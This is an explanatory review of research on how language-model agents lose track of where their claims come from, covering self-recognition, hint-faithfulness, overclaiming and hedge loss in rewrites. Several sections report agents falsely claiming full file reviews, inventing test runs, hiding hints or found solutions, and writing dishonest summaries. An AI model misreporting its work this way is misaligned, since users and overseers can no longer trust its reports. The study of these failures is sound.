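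Nobody appears to have published a probe that separates claims a model has seen, been told, inferred or assumed. Zhang and colleagues use "provenance probes" to test how models weigh sources, but these are questions put to the model, and the researchers say they make no claim about its internal state. Other researchers have studied how a network represents who is speaking, but the speaker doesn't always match the type of source. For example, an engineer can paste a line from a log into a message.

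The nearest comparison comes from the coin experiments, which examined behaviour. Li and colleagues gave models a record of tosses, a source's report, or an instruction to assume a certain chance of heads. When they asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, no model revised the assumption after seeing new tosses, but five of the six models tested in most detail revised what the source had reported. So the models treated a reported claim differently from an assumed one. When the researchers asked about the next toss instead, four models revised the assumption too, which makes it less likely that models keep a stable internal label marking it as an assumption.

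A good probe experiment on seen and told claims would be hard to design because the context nearly always includes words such as "the log shows" or "an engineer wrote". A text-only baseline would therefore score close to 100%, and no probe could beat it. Researchers could avoid this problem with a transplant. They could have a model read "the old server is unused" once as the output of a connection check and once as an engineer's message, then copy the cache entries for that sentence from one run to the other. If the model became more willing to switch the server off, the network would be storing the source with the claim and using it. Hua and colleagues' result suggests that labels would matter a great deal here. Qwen2.5-VL-32B relied heavily on the markers to find the text beside a picture when that text was called a "document", but hardly needed them when it was called "text".

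Researchers need to know the right label for each claim before they can train a probe to distinguish inferred claims from assumed ones. Brink and colleagues could establish that a model knew a name by asking for it without the passage, but no similar test shows whether an agent inferred that a log is in UTC or assumed it. The agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably show this either, because models sometimes leave out a hint that they used.

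## Whether a model can tell its own words from words it was given

Much of what an agent reads is its own earlier writing. By morning, the context of the agent moving the database contains the engineer's message, the backup log and the agent's own remark that the transfer is complete, which it inferred from falling disk use. If the agent later mistakes that remark for the engineer's, it will treat its own inference as something it was told and see less reason to check the disk again. In an experiment from July 2026, most of the six open models tested could hardly tell after a short delay whether a word had come from the user or from the model itself, although they could still look back at the conversation.

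### How people tell thoughts from perceptions

People have the same problem, without a transcript to consult. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard theory, called the source monitoring framework. Memories normally aren't labelled with their source, so people infer it from qualities such as how much detail a memory contains about sights, sounds, places, feelings and mental effort. For example, someone who remembers how a news story sounded, but has no picture of it, will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio.

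People make most of these judgments quickly, but they check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. In an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell describe a person who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party but rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that week.

The framework grew out of the narrower idea of reality monitoring, a term Johnson and Raye introduced in 1981 for the way people decide whether they perceived something or only thought of it. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, and memories of imagined ones more traces of the thinking that produced them. Judging by these differences usually works, but it sometimes gives the wrong answer because some dreams are more vivid than some real events. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often remember hearing "needle",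 presumably because they thought of it while listening. People who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it.

People sometimes present someone else's idea as their own without realising it, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a computer at finding words in puzzles, and later listed some of the computer's words among their own. The opposite mistake, crediting someone else with your own idea, gets less attention. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016), Hollins, Lange and colleagues had pairs of people take turns thinking up ideas and later list either their own or their partner's. Both lists contained ideas from the wrong person, but people credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's. The errors were more common after a delay.

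*Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) found a similar bias with word pairs. Its 45 participants saw or heard familiar pairs such as "bacon and eggs", but sometimes the second word was missing and they had to imagine it. Later they were given only the first word and had to say whether they had perceived the second, imagined it or never met the pair. They mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. They were also worse at recognising the words they had imagined when they heard the pairs through headphones than when they read them on a screen. The framework predicts this, because a word spoken silently in the head resembles a heard word more than a printed one.

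### Word pairs for language models

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted this task for models. They tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, each with and without training that prepares a model to run on less precise numbers, and two Llama models from Meta. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters. Llama 4 is larger, but runs only part of its network for each token.

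For each pair, a model did four things:

1. It wrote the second word. If the user's message contained that word, the model had to copy it. If there was a blank, it had to think of a word.
2. It rated how closely the two words were related, from 0 to 100.
3. It said whether the second word was "external" (supplied in the task) or "internal" (its own).
4. It rated its confidence in that judgment from 1 to 6.

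The model did all four in one reply in the single-turn condition and over four consecutive turns in the chained condition. All six models identified their own words every time in both conditions. This was easy, since the blank was in a message they had just read.

The models made more mistakes with supplied words, largely because they miscopied them. The smaller Gemma model, with 12 billion parameters, wrote a different word from the one supplied in 63% of single-turn trials. If the user supplies "needle" and the model writes "pin", the answer "internal" is scored as wrong, even though it is a fair description of "pin". But miscopying can't explain all the mistakes. In the chained condition, the same model miscopied only 10% of supplied words, yet its accuracy on the words it copied correctly fell from 100% to 54%.

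### After a delay

In the delayed condition, a model first went through 10 or 20 pairs without being asked about sources. Then it was shown the first word of each pair again and had to identify where the second word had come from. Ranjan and colleagues ran 200 such conversations for each model and setting. In half of the settings, they told the model after every trial whether its answer was correct.

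| | Own words identified | Supplied words identified | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38% | 76% | 57% |
| With feedback | 57% | 57% | 57% |

The top row mostly reflects a habit of answering "external", rather than good memory for supplied words and bad memory for the models' own. A model that always gave this answer would score 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own without remembering anything. One of the larger Gemma models came close, calling all of its own words external in 376 of 400 conversations without feedback.

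To separate memory from habit, Ranjan and colleagues used a standard measure from psychology,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of its own words that a model labels as its own, and F is the share of supplied words that it wrongly labels as its own. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A model that can't tell the two kinds of word apart has equal shares and scores 0, regardless of which answer it gives more often. A model with H at 84% and F at 16% scores 1 − (−1) = 2. Without feedback, most of the models scored about 0. The exception was Llama 3.3, which scored 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

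Feedback removed the lean towards "external" but didn't change the simple average, so across the six models it seems to have changed the guesses more than it improved them. The effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 improved slightly after 10 pairs, to 2.3. The smaller Gemma model fell to −0.95, meaning it labelled supplied words as its own more often than the words it had made up. To be wrong so consistently, it must have had some information about the source but attached the labels the wrong way round. Ranjan and colleagues studied only behaviour, so they can't say why.

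With feedback, the models were right only 57% of the time, even though the conversation contained something close to a written source label for each word. They had also received feedback when they first went through the pairs, and those messages named the kind of trial, for example "a perceived trial type".

Feedback also multiplied the odds of miscopying a supplied word by 3.7. Ranjan and colleagues warn that correction may increase the errors it is meant to fix. That is possible, but feedback also made the conversations longer and more cluttered, and the experiment can't separate the effect of correction from the effect of length and clutter. Without feedback, models identified 79% of the supplied words they had copied correctly and 68% of those they hadn't. With feedback, miscopying no longer explained the mistakes about sources.

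When models judged the source straight away, they were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. After a delay, confidence did not help identify mistakes, as the average difference within a conversation was 0.001 points on the six-point scale. After feedback on 10 pairs, Llama 3.3, the best model at the task, tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

Some of the failures may come from the software. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models in Ollama with its default context limit, so a conversation that outgrew the limit would have lost its oldest turns, including some of the answers. That could matter for 20 pairs with feedback, but it is a poor explanation for 10 short pairs without feedback, where most models were already guessing.

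These models are also fairly small by late 2026 standards, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Llama 4 did no better than models with far fewer parameters, and Ranjan and colleagues suspect that performance depends on how much of a network runs at once. This is little more than a guess, with evidence from only six models in two families.

### Speaker tags

In the delayed test, a model couldn't tell its own words from given ones just by knowing who wrote each message, because it had to write the second word in its own reply whether it had chosen the word or been given it. In ordinary use, an agent's first clue to who wrote something is the tag on the message.

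Models receive a conversation as one continuous text. Software first puts the conversation into a chat template, a fixed format that marks where each message begins and which role it belongs to. The usual roles are "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model, and agents often have another for tool outputs. The role markers are also tokens in the text, so the network has to learn to apply each one to the words that follow it.

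Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether networks do this. In October 2026 they reported results for 25 open models from 14 developers. They took 150 short descriptions, with no "I" or "you" and no instructions in them, and presented each one as an assistant, a user and a system message. Only the tag and its formatting changed. Then they compared the activations for the three versions:

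R = D(user, system) / ½[D(assistant, user) + D(assistant, system)]

D is the distance between the activations for two versions of the same text. R is 1 if all three versions are equally far apart, and smaller if the assistant version is farther from the other two. In Qwen3.8-27B, R was already 0.26 after the first layer, so the assistant version was about four times as far from the other two as they were from each other. The researchers call this separation a self-index, and found one in 13 of the 25 models.

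They also asked each model who had written the message: the model, the user or the system. Seven models answered "you" (meaning the AI assistant) at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for the others, and all seven had a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of all seven falling among the 13 would be

C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

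where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of n. The other six models with a self-index failed to recognise their messages. Several models succeeded only after reasoning, but reasoning didn't rescue any model that lacked the index.

This correlation could have many causes, so the researchers edited the activations. In each layer, they found the eight directions in which the assistant and user versions differed most. They then gave the assistant version of a message the user version's values along those directions, and vice versa. The table shows how often the models answered "you". The figures for after the edits were calculated from the size of each change.

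| Model | Assistant message | Same, index removed | User message | Same, index added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% | 1% | 0% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 1% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 3% | 0% | 51% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 7% | 5% | 25% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

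With the index removed, the models recognized almost none of their own messages. Adding it made most of the models claim a user's message as their own about half the time, though it had little effect on GLM-5.3-Flash. The edits barely changed the models' answers to an unrelated multiplication problem or to a question about the message's content.

The first column also shows that the standard for recognition was generous, since the models in three of the seven rows claimed their own messages less than half the time.

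The index affects what a model does as well as its answers about authorship. In a guessing game, one message said that its writer had picked the secret number. A model should wait for guesses if it wrote that message, and start guessing if the user did. When the researchers removed the index, gpt-oss-120b switched from waiting to guessing in all 100 games under one version of the rules. Removing it made no difference to Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, so that model must have worked out its role in some other way.

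For Qwen3.8-27B, part of the index depends on formatting. The model's chat template puts an empty reasoning block before every assistant message. When the researchers removed the block, the model without reasoning identified only 10% of its messages as its own, down from 79%. With reasoning, it still identified 63% when the block was missing. A developer who edits a chat template could therefore unknowingly change how well a model identifies its own messages.

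Neither capability nor architecture explains which models have the index. The index had almost no relation to scores on a test of graduate-level science questions, and two older Qwen models with the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B lack it. Li, Li and colleagues guess that it comes from training on agent tasks, where a model does better if it keeps its own records apart from everything else. Comparing versions of a model from before and after such training could test this.

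The descriptions in this experiment were deliberately bland, so tags may have less effect in ordinary text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model's internal representation of who is speaking can depend more on a text's style than on its tag.

### Words placed in a model's reply

In the self-index experiment, the researchers put descriptions that the models had not written under the assistant tag and counted "you" as the right answer. The experiment therefore shows whether a model treats text under that tag as its own, not whether it can identify text it produced. Testing that requires inserting text the model didn't write into its turns and checking whether it denies having written it.

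In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked a Claude model which word a sentence about a crooked painting brought to mind, then wrote the unrelated word "bread" as the model's reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Anthropic first released these results in October 2025, so the models tested are now several generations old.

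The model could disown "bread" without any self-knowledge, since anyone reading the exchange would think the word was a slip. Lindsey repeated the test after adding the activation pattern for "bread" to the network at a point before the reply. The text was the same, but the model now tended to accept the word as intended, and could even make up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern for some other word didn't have this effect.

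Lindsey takes this as evidence that the model checks a reply against its own earlier activations, which normally contain some trace of what it was about to say. But the added pattern may have made bread more relevant to the conversation, so that the word was less unexpected when the model processed it again, which would require no record of an intention. On either account, the model's answer depended on more than the text, as it did when Afendulev and colleagues copied cache entries between runs and changed what models reported about their sources.

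The LessWrong post *response to introspective awareness research* objects that Lindsey equates introspective awareness with detecting a signal from outside. The objection applies best to a different experiment, in which he asked models whether they noticed an injected concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so in about 20% of trials, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*. In the "bread" test, the model wasn't trying to detect anything, and the injected pattern fooled it. The test leaves it uncertain whether models rely on such patterns when nobody has tampered with them.

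### How far the human comparison holds

Ranjan and colleagues point out several similarities between their models and people. Both are far from perfect at identifying sources after a delay, tend to credit their own words to someone else, and can be as sure of a wrong source as of a right one.

The conditions were not equal, however. The participants in Garrison and colleagues' experiment had only their memories. The models had a transcript, provided that the software hadn't cut it short, so their failure was in looking up the pairs. A fairer test would give people the transcript and ask them to look up each pair, and anyone who could read would get nearly all of them right.

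The lean towards "external" that people and models share probably has different causes too. People expect to remember the effort of thinking something up, so when they find no trace of effort, they assume the idea came from someone else. Nothing in the models' results suggests a weak trace of effort. A model that answers "external" in nearly every trial of a conversation may just be biased towards that answer.

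Models rated their own pairs about 13 points more closely related than the supplied ones, presumably because a model fills a blank with whatever fits best. That difference would have been a good clue if models judged sources from qualities, as people do, but most of them still couldn't tell the two apart. In people, relatedness clearly causes mistakes about source. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object if it resembled something they really had seen.

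An agent's situation is closer to a human's when it no longer has the transcript. Suppose its software clears the old conversation and passes the remark about the finished transfer back to it in a user message. The agent has no memory of writing the remark, which is now tagged as somebody else's.

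## How inferences and assumptions turn into premises during reasoning

An agent can lose track of what a claim is based on even when its software keeps and correctly tags every message. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes part of the context for the next. An early guess can reappear later as fact, although the agent has learned nothing new.

### How a guess loses its "if"

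In this invented example, the agent moving the database is deciding whether to switch off the old server.

| Step | What the agent writes | How it treats "the transfer is complete" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disk use has been falling. If the copy job hasn't crashed, the transfer is probably complete. | As an inference with a condition |
| 2 | The transfer is probably complete, so I'll look at the backup next. | As an inference without the condition |
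| 3 | The backup ended at 02:10. Since the transfer is complete, I won't need to restore it. | As a premise |
| 4 | The data is on the new server and nobody uses the old one. I can switch it off. | As a fact that needs no mention |

The condition in step 1 is important because a crashed copy job would also make disk use fall. The condition stays in the context, so the network could still use it at step 4. But step 3 already states the claim in the form that step 4 needs, and nothing makes the model go back and check what the claim was based on.

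In logic, someone who assumes A and derives B has shown only "if A, then B", and has to establish A before using B alone. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the job crashed, and that if the job didn't crash, the transfer is 95% likely to be complete. The chance that the transfer is complete is then 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 81%. Step 4 also depends on the engineer's word that nobody uses the old server. If that is 80% reliable and the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is only 0.81 × 0.80 ≈ 65%.

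*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case much like this one. An app was playing silence, and an assessment the coding agent had delegated suggested that one audio component might not be receiving any sound. The agent's final report stated as fact that this component's output "doesn't carry audio data", although no test had isolated the component as the cause. In another case, an agent tested a plugin's startup with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next try.

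These cases come from a collection of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 25 of them, the agent had stated an unproven cause as established, and in 56 it had treated an edit or a limited check as proof that something worked. Up to a quarter of the claims therefore resemble the invented example. Yang and colleagues counted only three "source attribution errors", in which an agent credits information to an observation, publication or component that it didn't come from. Such errors could still be common, because the collection includes only challenged claims, and users are unlikely to challenge a true claim that merely has the wrong source.

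An agent's wording often doesn't show readers which claims are guesses. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 reported accurate figures from result files and three invented claims about how an experiment worked, all in the same tone. The model also based a ranked list of likely criticisms on a structure it hadn't verified. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's review of 886 work sessions, describes the same behavior in Claude Mythos 5, which skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

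### Whether later steps catch the mistake

Concern about compounding errors is older than today's agents. In a simple example from the coin-toss experiments, models that miscounted the tosses in their reasoning then answered from the wrong total. But a wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which a model could still reach the right answer after researchers inserted errors into its written reasoning or cut it short. Models trained to reason at length also often recheck a step and correct it.

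A model that recovers after an error is inserted into its reasoning may have noticed the error, or it may not have been relying on the written step. If it wasn't relying on that step, the dropped "if" in the invented example might do less harm than it seems, but the written reasoning would also be a poor record of where the answer came from. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found mismatches between the written reasoning and how the model reached its answer on ordinary test questions, without planted errors or hints. Models trained to reason had fewer mismatches than others, but still had some.

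Something usually has to prompt a correction. Fable 5 acknowledged that it had invented details after the user challenged inconsistencies in its account and checked the source documents. The agent with the database has nothing to prompt a correction unless a query on the new server fails, and by then it may have switched off the old server.

### Answers taken from a hint

Researchers can give a model an answer and test whether it misstates how it reached that answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. When the models left out the hint, they presented an answer they had been told as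 one they had inferred. Their reasoning in these cases was also longer, on average, than when they mentioned the hint.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, and then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it had depended on the hint. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list of answers.

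| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to acknowledge a hint about what they had supposedly said before. Chance may explain part of this, because almost any change to a prompt can alter some answers, and in those cases the hint had no influence for the models to acknowledge. The sixth hint, which added no text, changed 186 answers. If chance also caused 186 of the 650 changes in the first row, the models acknowledged the hint in about 50% of the rest.

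Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, above its earlier 39%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When a second method accepted any matching keyword, the rate for the professor hint rose from 54% to 97%. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" has mentioned the hint, but may still present B as its own conclusion.

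Users who see only the final answer learn even less. A keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a one-letter answer cannot include a source.

All of Young's hints were in the user's message, whereas agents get much of their information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, compared the two routes with identical text. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's preferences, such as their political leaning, and asked for help with something the preference could affect. The information was either a summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. If F is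 the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision to follow it, then

unreported influence = F × (1 − V)

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning acknowledges this in 60% of them, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without acknowledging it.

In all 15 models, V was lower when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. V was also lower for raw material than for summaries, so the models were less likely to report a preference when they had to infer it. Some answers probably matched the preference by chance, since each question had only two sides. To reduce this problem, the researchers kept only the cases where the model took no firm side without the information.

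This experiment comes closest to measuring how a claim's source affects the way models report it, although it varies the channel rather than the source type. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven of them, but in some cases only because they got worse at reporting what the user had told them.

In ordinary programming, the "hint" may be a finished solution already in the agent's workspace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes coding tasks where this was the case, for instance because the workspace contained a newer release of the same software package. The model used such a solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The card gives one rate for all tasks and another for tasks where the model found the solution, and doesn't make clear which one the 70.1% is. Claude Opus 5 had a higher rate. Most users would assume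 that a model that doesn't mention the solution worked out the fix itself, even though it hasn't claimed to.

### Checks that never happened

Agents also report observations they never made. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, one of the early reports of a model claiming actions it hadn't taken. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims to graders that, during training, had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained its models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

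Smyth and colleagues tested 12 newer models on five tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted in each model's context. Software recorded what each agent had opened, and counted a file as read if any line found only in that file had appeared in the agent's context. An agent therefore failed this test only if, for at least one file, it had seen no such line.

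Agents left files unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they told the user in those runs. Each model in the table had 100 runs in total.

| Model | Runs with unread files | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
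| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| All 12 models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

This directly measures one source error, in which an agent reports having seen a file it hasn't seen. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

The measurement can't detect when an agent reports something it was told as something it saw. Many agents gave part of the work to subagents, which are copies of a model that each do one piece of a task. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if a subagent had read it, so a main agent could write "I read every file" based on a subagent's report and still pass. They also quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

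These percentages don't apply to agents' work in general, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 randomly sampled real reports from coding agents, but this figure covers every kind of misreporting. Some agents do run the checks expected of them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI had run the tests before their final message in all 288 steps examined.

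Developers' own measurements are much lower. According to Anthropic's card, Mythos 5.1 clearly contradicted its own actions in 0.18% of training episodes, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the classifier was designed to flag only clear-cut cases. In another Anthropic test, described by the agency Digital Applied (2026), models summarised a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5.

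Yet Fable 5 concealed or denied the gap in 40 of its 53 incomplete file reviews. A likely reason for the difference is that a failed test leaves an error message in the context, while an unread file leaves no message, so the agent has to compare the list of files with the commands it ran to notice the gap. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

If agents forgot what they had checked, they should sometimes deny checks they had made as well as claim checks they hadn't. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the record contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, and an agent rarely finishes a job and then reports that it failed. Still, the pattern fits Smyth and colleagues' suggestion that training has rewarded the appearance of success.

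An example from Anthropic's card suggests that the network can contain the right information while the model writes something else. In a chat where it couldn't run code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote a new computer opponent for a game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences, and for the point where the model made this claim, the tool produced "never actually ran it in the session". If that description is accurate, the model invented the runs rather than losing track of where its claim came from. However, the tool's output is also generated text, and the investigation was looking for such mismatches in transcripts that monitoring had already flagged.

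In other cases an agent makes a real observation but attributes it to the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) separates invented results in research papers from real results that an agent credits to the wrong experiment. Similar mistakes occur in software work. In the AgentSWE tests, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the output of its final program after running only earlier versions. An agent in Yang and colleagues' collection reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had been of the old one. Both agents assumed that a real result still held after a change. A record of the commands an agent ran would reveal an invented check, but it would reveal these mistakes only if it also identified the version each command tested.

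### Assumptions the user never hears about

Some assumptions concern the task. A user may ask an agent to move a database by morning without saying whether it is allowed to switch off the old server. The agent can ask, state an assumption and continue, or assume an answer without saying so.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often research agents do each of these. They took questions from three sets of research tasks and removed details that real users had often left out, such as the time period, the technical terms or the kind of answer they wanted. The table covers the vaguest questions, and each range gives the lowest and highest figures across the three sets.

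| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

The agents' answers got 26% to 65% worse when scored against the full question. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited documents supported the claims about as often as before. In one example, the operation was left out of a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy, and the agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood. An agent can therefore cite a good source for every claim in a report that rests on an unsupported guess about what the user wanted.

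Wen and colleagues also traced where the words in the agents' search queries came from. When the user's question was vaguer, more of these words had not appeared in the question, the earlier searches or the documents found so far. The agents had probably filled in missing details with what they recalled from training, although a simple synonym would also count as a new word.

Stating an assumption didn't improve the answers. In three of four comparisons, agents that stated one lost more quality than agents that showed no awareness of a gap. This may be because they stated assumptions mainly when the question was hardest to guess. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that a user who reads "I assumed you meant patients who cough up blood" can correct it at once.

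It isn't clear how many users would have had that chance, because the researchers classified each run from the agent's reasoning and final answer together. An assumption that appeared only in the reasoning still counted as stated. *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with missing information, has a "false confidence" label that applies whether an agent states its assumption or only acts on it. Neither measure shows how often an assumption appears in the final report.

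Missing permissions matter more than missing preferences when an agent can change things. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents rarely asked for clarification when a task's constraints were unclear, and they complied with those constraints less well as a result. *AM-Bench* recommends that users specify beforehand which operations an agent may perform and which changes need approval. For the database move, that means saying whether the agent may switch off the old server, because a user who learns in the morning that it is off has no chance to object beforehand.

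## What happens to hedges and attributions in rewriting and handoffs

An assumption that an agent states in its report can still disappear when other agents or people summarise the report, rewrite it for new readers or turn it into instructions. They usually work from the text alone, and they can keep what a claim is about while changing how certain it sounds and where it seems to come from. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, most language models made claims firmer or broader more often than they weakened them, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measured it.

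### Four versions of one sentence

Suppose the agent moving the database leaves a careful note, and three later agents each make one small change.

| Change | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | According to the engineer, the connection logs suggest that the old server may be unused |
| Hedge dropped | According to the engineer, the connection logs suggest that the old server is unused |
| Stronger verb | According to the engineer, the connection logs show that the old server is unused |
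| Attribution lost | The connection logs show that the old server is unused |

Each version has the right server and logs, so a check for factual errors might find nothing wrong. Dropping "may" removes a hedge (a word or phrase that lowers the certainty of a claim), and replacing "suggest" with "show" makes the claim firmer. Both changes are certainty inflation, in which a rewrite states a claim more firmly than the original did. The last change removes the attribution, the words that name who or what a claim came from. Readers can no longer tell that an engineer interpreted the logs. They will probably think the agent read the logs itself, and so mistake a told claim for a seen one.

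### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, describe a real case from radiology. A report gave the lung disease COPD as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, and Qwen3-8B's paraphrase simply attributed the space to COPD. To find out how often this happens, the researchers defined the change in certainty as

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

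where c is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1. Their distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't 0, so it counts changes in both directions.

Scoring the certainty of one text at a time works badly. An older classifier gave a sentence 0.997 for certainty when it said that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 when it said that they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4-mini compare the two texts directly, without telling it which was the original, and choose one of five answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B". They asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted the pair as a tie if the model picked a different text each time.

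A group of 129 people also compared pairs from a set of 240, and they often disagreed. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-5.4-mini's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. The model is therefore a better guide to the average reader than one person is, but when readers disagree this much, a slight change of wording may have no agreed direction.

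### How often models change it

The researchers gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They had chosen half of the X-ray sentences for their hedges. The models paraphrased the scientific sentences or rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*, and paraphrased the X-ray sentences or simplified them for a patient.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Raised per lowered, science | Raised per lowered, X-ray |
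|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The percentages are distortion rates. The last two columns show how many times a model raised certainty for each time it lowered it, which is usually between 1.5 and 2.

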